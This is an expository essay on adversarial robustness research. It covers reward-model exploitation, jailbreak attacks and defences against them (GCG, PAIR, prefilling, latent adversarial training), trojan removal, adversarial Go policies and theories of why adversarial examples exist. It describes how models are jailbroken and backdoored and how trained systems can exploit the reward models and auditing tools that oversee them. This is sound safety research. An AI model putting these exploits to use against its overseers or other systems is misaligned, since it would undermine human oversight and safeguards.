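OpenAI defined adversarial examples by the attacker's intention and illustrated the danger with a stop sign altered with stickers or paint. Neither the definition nor the example required a norm bound, but most of the methods researchers had at the time were for small perturbations.

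### When the attacker is another AI system

A more specific reason is how developers train AI systems. What people want is hard to write as a formula, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an output. They then train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this puts the main system in the position of an attacker. Training can find and exploit any error in the reward model that gives an output an undeserved high rating, much as an attack finds a classifier's errors. They concluded that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness.

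A reward model might rate nearly every answer correctly but give top marks to a kind of gibberish that makes up one in a million random answers. A test on 1,000 random answers would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Training that optimizes for higher ratings is much more likely to find it, because it doesn't sample answers at random. A low average error on random answers is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will stay accurate under this kind of optimization.

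*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, extended the argument to most of the methods then proposed for aligning advanced AI. These methods typically use "helper" systems to train or check a main system, and they fail if the main system can exploit the helper. The essay includes subjective ratings of this danger for several methods.

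| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work that is hard to judge) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated imitation of a model assisted by copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
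| Tools that audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's incentive to exploit flaws in the helper is high when the helper's verdict is the training signal, and low in imitation, because the system only has to match its examples. An auditing tool is safer if developers use it once, at the end. But they are unlikely to scrap an expensive system that fails a single check, and each time they adjust the training and try again, the system gets another chance to pass by exploiting a flaw in the tool.

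The essay noted, as some existing evidence for the concern, that reward models for language models still gave high ratings to gibberish, which is why developers penalise the main system for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The essay gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. It counted the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, a much weaker condition than correct labels throughout a norm ball.

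Both texts had reservations about the norm-bounded problem. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that simplified problems help research but advised against concentrating on any one of them. The FAR.AI essay described Lp perturbations as "a limited threat model" and favored research on alignment methods that still work when the helper systems they rely on are vulnerable, because robustness research had made only modest progress despite a great deal of attention. It also noted that safety researchers had often expected systems to become robust on their own as they grew more capable, and that people concerned with existential risk had done comparatively little work on the problem. Safety research had adopted the topic and the habit of worst-case thinking without making the norm ball its central problem.

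### Doubts about the borrowing

Adversarial examples were also useful for recruitment because they got machine-learning researchers to think about alignment. One can accept this and still doubt that alignment researchers should spend their own time on adversarial examples.

An attacker in the standard problem picks an input because the model gets it wrong, but an agent that maximises a learned reward picks an action because its rating is high, and many highly rated actions are good. This difference is a reason to doubt that the standard problem is a good test of alignment. A closer test might give a program noisy samples of an unknown function, restrict it to a region where it has seen little data, and ask it to choose the best point there or decline to choose. Its score would depend on how far its choice fell short of the true maximum. In that setting, the usual adversarial example is an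 odd special case in which the program has only two options and an attacker has chosen both.

This objection is weaker when the optimisation is strong, because the more options an agent compares, the more likely it is that the highest-rated one ranks first because of a rating error. The objection still counts against the norm ball, though. An agent searching for reward doesn't have to stay close to an original image, so robustness to small perturbations would protect a reward model against only a small part of what the search could find.

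A different worry is that such work depends on the technology of its day. By 2018, safety researchers were discussing whether a change in how engineers build AI might remove the problems they were studying, or leave the problems in place and make the solutions useless. The replacement of horses by cars shows both outcomes. In the 1890s, New York had more than 100,000 working horses, and their manure threatened public health. An engineer could sensibly have worked on better ways to remove it, until cars made the problem irrelevant. Collisions with pedestrians continued, but the devices that now reduce the harm, such as traffic lights and airbags, were not developed from methods for stopping runaway horses.

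Norm-bounded research assumes a model that developers train once and then deploy, and most of its attacks need gradients. Much safety research now concentrates on language models, which are also trained once before deployment and also have gradients. But their input is text, and a word can't be changed by 8/255 the way a pixel value can.

### Moving the ball inside a language model

The attacks that most concern developers of language models are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it was trained to refuse. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One attack method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix, a string of tokens to add to the end of a harmful request. Because tokens are discrete, the search may need hundreds of thousands of evaluations of the model to produce one attack. R2D2,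 the first adversarial training method to improve language models' resistance to a range of attacks, trained against GCG suffixes and therefore took a lot of computation.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search by attacking the model's token embeddings instead of the tokens themselves. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously. If a prompt has embeddings e₁, …, eₙ, the attacker may add a change δᵢ to each eᵢ, as long as ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε. Each embedding then has its own norm ball, and gradient steps work as they do on pixels.

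Every harmful prompt in the training set comes with a safe answer y, which was always the same short refusal, and a harmful answer h. The attack looks for the change inside the balls that makes h most likely:

δ* = argmax_(‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε) log p_θ(h | e + δ)

Training then adjusts the weights θ to solve

min_θ { −E[ log p_θ(y | e + δ*) − log p_θ(h | e + δ*) ] − E_u[ log p_θ(a | q) ] }

Here p_θ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and E averages over the harmful prompts. The first bracket makes the refusal more likely under attack and the harmful answer less likely. The last term averages over ordinary questions q with good answers a, and is needed because earlier work found that models trained without it may refuse everything. The training loop still contains an attack, as in the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, but the attack is now targeted.

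Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of the model's token embeddings and used ten attack steps. Training required 299 times less computation than R2D2. They applied the method, and a variant that needs no ordinary questions, to five models with between two and seven billion parameters. The trained models became much more resistant to GCG and to two attacks that write more natural prompts, and in the best cases no attack succeeded. The main tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the true attack success rate could be as high as about 7% even where no attack succeeded. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. Earlier evaluations had missed this because they used different prompt formats for safety tests and usefulness tests.

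Other researchers placed the ball deeper in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into an early part f, which turns an input into internal activations, and a later part g, which turns the activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training adds the change δ to the input, so the model computes g(f(x + δ)). Latent adversarial training adds it to the activations:

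min_θ Σᵢ max_(‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε) L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

This objective differs from the ordinary one only in where δ enters, but the purpose changed much more. Computer-vision researchers had used latent attacks to make models resist ordinary norm-bounded attacks with little computation. Casper and colleagues wanted to remove failures that developers had not thought to look for. They credited posts on the idea that the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn wrote between 2019 and 2022. A harmful behaviour may have a trigger so rare that nobody finds it by trying inputs. But if the behaviour depends on a pattern of activations inside the network, an attacker who can alter the activations directly may be able to set it off without knowing the trigger.

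Casper and colleagues tested this with trojans, hidden behaviours implanted by tampering with the training data. They then trained the models further on clean data and checked whether the trojans remained. For an ImageNet classifier, they also measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Latent training improved this trade-off by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Its advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features. In a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. In the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of every method made a trojan more entrenched.

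Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, got stronger results by using targeted latent attacks. Casper and colleagues' attacks had raised the loss in any way possible, whereas these minimised the loss on a specific harmful answer. They used PGD at four layers of the network, with a separate L2 budget at each. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B-instruct before further training, after refusal training, and after refusal training with both embedding-space and latent attacks added.

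| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (another language model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The last column combines two methods, so it doesn't show how much the latent attacks added. On Llama-2, R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes through the network as the combined training.

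Targeted latent attacks also helped remove trojans from five models, even though the training did not use the trojans' triggers. A standard method of training on preferences had done little to remove them. Latent attacks were less successful at erasing dangerous knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues used various erasure methods to lower models' scores on questions about biology and cyberattacks, then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples of the erased material. This recovered 74.7% of the lost performance on average, or 59.9% if the erasure had included latent attacks. All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters. A person could still jailbreak the hardened Llama-3 model by posing as a history student and asking how people make Molotov cocktails.

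### What the radius no longer means

In pixel space, the norm ball stood for the judgement that the label stays the same, which anyone could check by looking at the changed picture. This check isn't available for activations, because people can't tell by looking at a changed activation whether it still represents the same request. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of sizes and kept those that worked.

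The missing judgement can matter in practice. If the embedding ball around a request for bomb-making instructions were large enough to reach from "bomb" to "cake", training would teach the model to refuse to help with a cake. A small enough radius avoids this, but the only way to tell if the radius is small enough is to train the model and see whether it starts refusing harmless requests.

The ball also no longer describes what an attacker can do. Because the vocabulary is finite, almost no point in an embedding ball corresponds to text a user could type. A jailbreak that adds twenty tokens to a prompt also lies outside the ball, because the ball keeps the number of tokens fixed. Casper and colleagues said that they were not defending against anyone with access to the activations. They saw an advantage in including states that no real input could reach, since these might expose failures that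 a search through real inputs would miss.

Under the 2019 guidelines, a defence succeeded if it withstood attacks inside its stated budget. A latent or embedding-space defence is useful only if training inside the ball protects the model against attacks outside it, so its robust accuracy within the ball matters little. The evidence that this happens is mostly experimental. Two years after the first results, Fu and Wang (2026) wrote in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* that nobody knew why training on altered embeddings helps against attacks made of tokens.

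Fu and Wang offered the first theoretical account. They studied a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, which learned to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. They proved an upper limit on its error under attack that falls as the radius used in training grows. The limit also depends on how unevenly the embedding step stretches different directions, so they penalized this unevenness when training real language models. In tests on six models and six attacks, the penalty improved the balance between resistance to jailbreaks and usefulness.

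The proof explains only part of the puzzle. The inputs in Fu and Wang's simplified model are lists of continuous numbers, so a small change to an input changes its embedding in a regular way. Real tokens are discrete, so the proof leaves out the jump from continuous changes to discrete ones, which was what needed explaining.

*MixAT* (2025) kept the embedding ball and added real-text attacks to the training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this improved on purely continuous training at a similar running time, which suggests that the ball alone had left gaps. The same paper cites 2025 work with evidence that training against suffixes of one length can protect a model against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. Unlike a radius in activation space, a limit on suffix length can be checked by reading the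 prompt.

### Attacks without a ball

Some safety researchers dropped the norm bound altogether. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their attacker was another program, trained to beat KataGo, and it could make any legal move. There was no original input from which to measure a distance. The rules of Go decide who has won, so the researchers also didn't need to assume that changing an input left its correct label the same.

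The attacking program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* explains that the researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since these programs are trained solely to beat opponents and search through possible continuations before each move. An early version of the attack won 99% of its games when KataGo did not search, but lost once KataGo examined 32 positions per move. A later version still won 76% of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, although KataGo is already far stronger than any human at about 2,000. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the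 computation used to train KataGo.

These results bear more directly than any result about image classifiers on the hope that capable systems will become robust by themselves, because KataGo was already superhuman at Go. However, they come from one game, and without further adaptation the attack won only about 3% of games against two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A Go player on the team adapted the strategy after only a few games of trial and error and then beat Leela Zero frequently. Wang and colleagues also found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo adversarially trained to resist their attack.

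## The case for the norm ball: a simple problem to solve first

No set of rules determines the right label for a photograph the way the rules of Go determine who won a game. If an attacker may submit any image, someone has to decide what each one shows before judging whether the classifier made a mistake. Supporters of the norm-bounded problem value it partly because it avoids this difficulty. They also argue that no model can be safe without this kind of robustness, that nobody has a formal definition of similarity to replace the norm, and that the problem has taught researchers much about how networks learn.

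### Scoring answers without new labels

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a lecture to security researchers, gave the original reasoning. Ideally, researchers would test a classifier on every possible input, but labelling images by hand is slow and expensive. Adversarial training also needs labels, because it alters each training image afresh on every pass through the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a run of 100 passes produces five million new images, and the defender needs a correct label for each.

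The solution is label propagation. Researchers take an image with a known label and assume that every image within distance ε of it has the same label, so a program can check the classifier's answers on images that nobody has looked at. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing what the image shows, because a larger ball lets researchers test more of the possible inputs. Goodfellow called it a common misconception that the changes are supposed to be imperceptible.

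The lower bound that proofs give on robust accuracy also depends on this assumption. A proof of robustness shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a correct answer stays correct only if the true label stays the same too. Mangal and colleagues state the assumption formally. Natural images with different true labels must be at least 2ε apart, and F*(x + δ) must equal F*(x) for every natural image x and every change δ within the budget, where F* is the function that gives the true label.

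Without the assumption about F*, the known label might be wrong for the altered image, and the test could count a correct answer as an error. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard datasets have the required gap of 2ε. But that gap is only between natural images and doesn't show how a person would label the images in between, so the assumption still rests on human judgement.

Goodfellow's own lecture contains the most direct objection, which is that label propagation can fail under some norms. He compared the distances between MNIST digits of different classes with the size of random noise that left a 4 still a 4. (He left out the 1s, because many of them look like 7s.)

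| Norm | Closest pair of different digits | Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 63 (a 3 and a 7) | 784 |
| L1 | 19.9 (a 7 and a 9) | 116 |
| L2 | 2.83 (a 4 and a 9) | 4.8 |
| L∞ | 0.76 (a 4 and a 9) | 0.3 |

An L2 ball large enough to include the noise could contain a digit of another class, and the test would count a classifier's correct label for that digit as an error. L0 and L1 have the same fault in this example, but L∞ does not. Goodfellow mainly wanted to discourage the use of L2, yet many certified defences, including randomised smoothing, still give L2 guarantees. They can avoid the problem by keeping the radius small. Mangal and colleagues compare certified defences at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is almost certainly too little to change what a photograph shows. But such a small ball covers very few of the inputs that researchers originally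 wanted to test.

### A toy problem by design

Goodfellow called the norm-bounded problem a toy game and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to breed. He thought the problem's clarity and difficulty made it useful for basic research, but he considered it irrelevant to most practical purposes. He expected real attacks to fall outside the norm ball, as the altered stop sign did. He thought finding a practical way to measure performance in more realistic settings was one of the best things anyone could do for the field.

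A toy problem is worth solving if the solution also works where performance is harder to measure. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method, perhaps a Bayesian neural network, would work far from labelled images, where researchers could not check it, as well as near them. A Bayesian neural network keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. By 2018 he was disappointed, because the best defences were trained directly on the metric used to test them and did not generalise outside the norm ball.

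Adversarial training raises a serious objection to the toy-problem argument. Robustness in the norm ball suggests wider robustness only if the model wasn't trained just on norm-ball attacks, and adversarial training comes close to doing that. Goodfellow recommended looking for methods that improve robustness without training on attacks, because he thought they were more likely to work against other kinds of attack.

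### What failure inside the ball proves

The argument from necessity doesn't depend on any hope of generalisation. Mangal and colleagues call norm-bounded robustness a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical. Let S be the set of changes inside the ball and T any larger set that contains all of S. An attacker who may use T may also use everything in S, so

robust accuracy against T ≤ robust accuracy against S

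If a change in S fools the classifier, the classifier isn't robust to T either. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 45.8% against 20-step PGD. It can't do better than that against an attacker who may use any change in the ball and also rotate the image.

The inequality gives an upper limit on robustness to T but no lower limit. Suppose classifier A scores 60% against S and 5% against T, while classifier B scores 50% and 30%. Both are consistent with the inequality, but a leaderboard based on S would rank A first. The argument therefore justifies rejecting a model that fails inside the ball, but not trusting one that succeeds there or expecting improvement inside the ball to bring any outside it.

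The argument also requires T to contain S. Someone who uploads an image file to a content filter can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign can change a few regions a great deal but cannot change the rest of the picture, so a classifier might fail inside the ball and still withstand every sticker. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the norm-bounded attacker is both too weak and too strong, because real attackers can make larger changes but may not control the whole input. Robustness inside the ball is a minimal requirement only against attackers who can make every change the ball allows.

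Carlini uses the same relation between small and large sets of changes to explain why constrained attacks are still interesting. In many real situations, an attacker can change an input drastically or invent a new one. Researchers work on constrained attacks because these are harder, and anyone who can fool a model within a small budget can also fool it with a larger one. But a small budget makes the defender's task easier, so Carlini's reason supports the ball more as a test of attack methods than as a goal for defences. He also regretted that his 2016 paper had not made clear that other kinds of attack matter.

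Mangal and colleagues add a reason that doesn't involve an attacker. They imagine a model that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls may often appear with dogs in the training data, but no person would use one to tell a dog from a cat. In their view, a perturbation that means nothing to people and still changes the label exposes the same kind of fault, because the model must be relying on something that should have no bearing on the answer. However, experiments on "non-robust features" suggest that a pattern can mean nothing to people and still be good evidence for the label.

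### A stand-in for similarity

Ideally, a classifier would give the same answer to any two images that show the same thing. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally define "show the same thing" for images in general, so a mathematical treatment needs a proxy. A second network trained to judge whether two images are alike would be a poor proxy, because an attacker could look for a change that fools both networks, and a proof that relied on the second network would guarantee nothing.

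Measuring changes to an image with a mathematical distance makes it possible to prove guarantees. Suppose a classifier receives an image that someone may have altered by up to ε, and a program proves that the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε of it. The original image must be in that region, so the classifier would have given it the same label, even though nobody knows exactly what the original was. That label may still be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error. If the proof fails, the system can decline to answer.

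Researchers can also adapt the method to changes that no ball of pixel values describes, such as rotations. Each rotation of an image depends on an angle, and limiting that angle to, say, 10 degrees gives a one-dimensional norm ball. This is part of what Mangal and colleagues mean when they call norm-bounded robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness.

Researchers need some proxy, but a norm ball in pixel space may not be a good one, and some tasks have better alternatives. Goodfellow pointed out that for malware detection, the relevant changes are those that rewrite a program's code while preserving what it does. He thought a better test should either label more points or describe a real threat more accurately, and he rejected the idea that researchers should be looking for a model of human perception. The argument for the norm ball is still somewhat persuasive for photographs,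 because Carlini judged in 2022 that researchers had not made much progress in finding better distance measures.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Small perturbations have also helped researchers study what classifiers learn. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse.

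A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change δ for each image:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Suppose one feature measures how pointed an animal's ears are, another measures a faint texture, and y · f(x) averages 0.5 for both. If an attacker can shift the ear feature by 0.2 and the texture feature by 1.9, the averages fall to 0.3 and −1.4. Ordinary training treats the two features as equally good evidence, but under attack the texture points to the wrong class.

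To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
2. Make a small perturbation that causes an ordinary classifier to answer "cat".
3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

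If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the original classifier, the new one should learn nothing that helps with real images. The table gives its accuracy when Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random and when they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat". The last column is for a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
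|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test, because a classifier that learns what dogs look like from this training set will label real dogs as cats. The new classifier was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

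Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until both produced nearly the same internal activations in an adversarially trained network. The altered image should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a classifier that was fairly robust on the original test set. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. This suggests that adversarial vulnerability comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

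The theory also offers an explanation of transfer. Networks trained separately may learn the same non-robust features, so a change that exploits one network's features will often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images relabelled by a fixed rule. Adversarial examples made for the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these images.

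In the mathematical model of Ilyas and colleagues, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. Suppose two classes differ by 0.03 along some direction, and images within each class have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along it. A classifier can use this difference because it is three standard deviations, but it is tiny in the attacker's norm. They concluded that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, since people choose the norm. On this view, adversarial training uses the norm ball to impose a human preference for some useful features over others.

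### Later challenges

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of responses from other researchers. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that reflect faults in a classifier rather than any property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues report that these examples don't transfer between models and can't be used to train a good classifier. They accept that non-robust features may be only one cause of adversarial examples.

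Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features, and that the new classifier could have learned from them. He found that when the new labels were random, such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the classifier's 88% accuracy. This objection is weaker for the results with the fixed rule, because there the robust features in the original images favour wrong answers.

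Non-robust features may also be less strange than they first seemed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They built versions of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary training on labels, and the other three used no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then tested a simple classifier that used what each network had learned. In the worst of the four cases, its accuracy with robust features was 79.1% of its accuracy with the original images, compared with 30.7% for non-robust features.

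Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work mainly for one kind of training. They had extracted both sets of features from classifiers trained on labels, so the extraction method alone is unlikely to explain the difference. They also found that training on the robust images gave only limited robustness under AutoAttack, which weakens the evidence that robustness can come from the data alone. But their results don't overturn the finding that ordinary classifiers can learn from perturbations that people can't interpret.

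### More features than dimensions

In 2025, two groups looked for an explanation inside the network. They used "feature" to mean a concept, such as "fur", that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than n features must let some of their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates the features that overlap with it.

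This does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Raising one of these features by 0.2 adds only 0.02 to the network's reading for "cat", but an attacker who raises all 50 by that amount adds 1.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were in the training data, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

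Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier, so for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because adversarial training may simplify activations in other ways. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once.

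Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more exact prediction. They studied a small linear network that compresses its input with a matrix of weights W and then scores each class c along a direction w_c. Under an L2 budget, the change that does most to raise the score of class k relative to class j is proportional to

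Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The changes that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the prediction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction and random directions score about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, and so no need for superposition, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

The same mechanism can explain why attacks transfer between networks. When features tended to occur together in the training data, separately trained networks arranged those features' directions more similarly. Attacks transferred 5% of the time with uncorrelated inputs and 98% with the most strongly correlated ones.

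The support is weaker in more realistic image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues forced vision transformers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes in only two dimensions before the final scores. The overlaps between class directions then predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The correlation was 0.79 in networks without the narrow layer when a strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions they effectively used. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

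### Benefits outside security

Supporters also point to advantages unrelated to attackers. Gorton and Lewis cite *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret, with internal units that correspond to concepts people understand. Less superposition would explain this, because a unit that helps represent fewer features is easier to describe.

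Mangal and colleagues also cite *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that norm-bounded robustness can help with transfer learning, in which developers reuse a trained network for a new task. The benefit is notable because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on the original task.

These findings support using the norm ball as a laboratory tool more than they support pursuing robustness inside it as a goal. The experiments needed a standard attack and some adversarially trained networks, both available since 2017. Nothing in the results suggests that raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a few more points would reveal much more about how networks learn. Like small perturbations, natural changes such as blur or fog can expose a network's reliance on superficial patterns.

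## The case against: no real attacker plays by these rules

Most papers that proposed defences described small perturbations as a security danger and their own methods as protection, and few presented the norm ball as a laboratory tool. In 2018 Gilmer and four colleagues from Google Brain and Princeton asked which attackers these methods would stop. One of the four was Goodfellow, who had helped to start this line of research. The group concluded that the papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They accepted small perturbations as a subject for basic machine learning research, and criticised only the claim that this work made real systems safer.

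### What attackers may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers mainly by how much freedom they have in choosing an input. For each kind of freedom, they looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack that way. They thought anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should be able to give at least one such example.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may do | Scenario |
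|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways that a person can't detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor in disguise walks past face-recognition cameras and guards |
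| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a certain content or function | A spammer sends an email that must still advertise a product |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A pirate streaming a fight can alter the video a great deal because viewers will put up with cropping, a wide border or footage filmed off a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Real pirates use such tricks. A disguised visitor has to look normal to the guards, but the guards never see the face underneath and so can't compare the two. Spammers can write a new email from scratch instead of altering a given one.

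Indistinguishability is a much stricter condition, because a person comparing the original with the altered version must find no difference. Gilmer and colleagues found no attacker who needed this. Many attackers would benefit from subtlety, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who can't hide a change completely can still make a visible one or start with a different input.

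Yet nearly all the defence papers had chosen the same rules. In well over fifty of them, the attacker receives a random input from the data and may add a perturbation up to a fixed Lp size. These rules come closest to the first row of the table, but Gilmer and colleagues thought they fitted even that row badly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but it can change a pixel's value by 0.8 where a dark pixel (0.1) sits next to a bright one (0.9). That is about 25 times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Two pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very different, one almost untouched and the other badly damaged. A larger budget would therefore admit more obvious changes along with the subtle ones.

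### Easier ways to cheat

Defence papers sometimes mentioned practical dangers. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether each danger fitted the standard rules, and whether an attacker with the stated goal would bother with adversarial perturbations.

The most common example was the altered stop sign, which OpenAI had also used. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and is certain to prevent the car from detecting a standing stop sign, in any light and from any angle. A subtle perturbation takes expertise and may not work on the car's model. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that need one never had one, so designers have to make self-driving cars safe without perfect sign detection.

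An attacker may prefer small changes to a road sign because a knocked-down sign soon attracts attention, whereas drivers might pass a subtly altered one for weeks. But this is no reason to keep the changes within a fixed limit, and the best-known altered signs had conspicuous stickers on them.

Malware is a better example in one respect, because its writers already try to evade detectors. At least two papers tried to defend malware detectors against attackers who could change only a few of the features that the detector extracts from a program. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware writers would take a random existing program and limit themselves to such changes. Malware writers can rewrite the code in countless ways as long as it still does its job, and some viruses already encrypt their contents and vary the code that decrypts them. Carlini (2021) wrote more bluntly in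 slides for a talk that "Lp perturbations don't matter" for malware.

Other examples were weak because even a successful attack would gain the attacker little. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a wrongly fined motorist would probably ask for a person to review the photograph. Mud or a reflective spray would defeat the human reviewer as well. Similarly, someone impersonating another person at a guarded checkpoint would choose a good mask over glasses that fool only the camera.

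### Trying unaltered images

The standard rules also leave out an attack that requires no perturbation. In what Gilmer and colleagues called the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because it misclassified some unaltered test images, and many made more of these errors than an undefended model.

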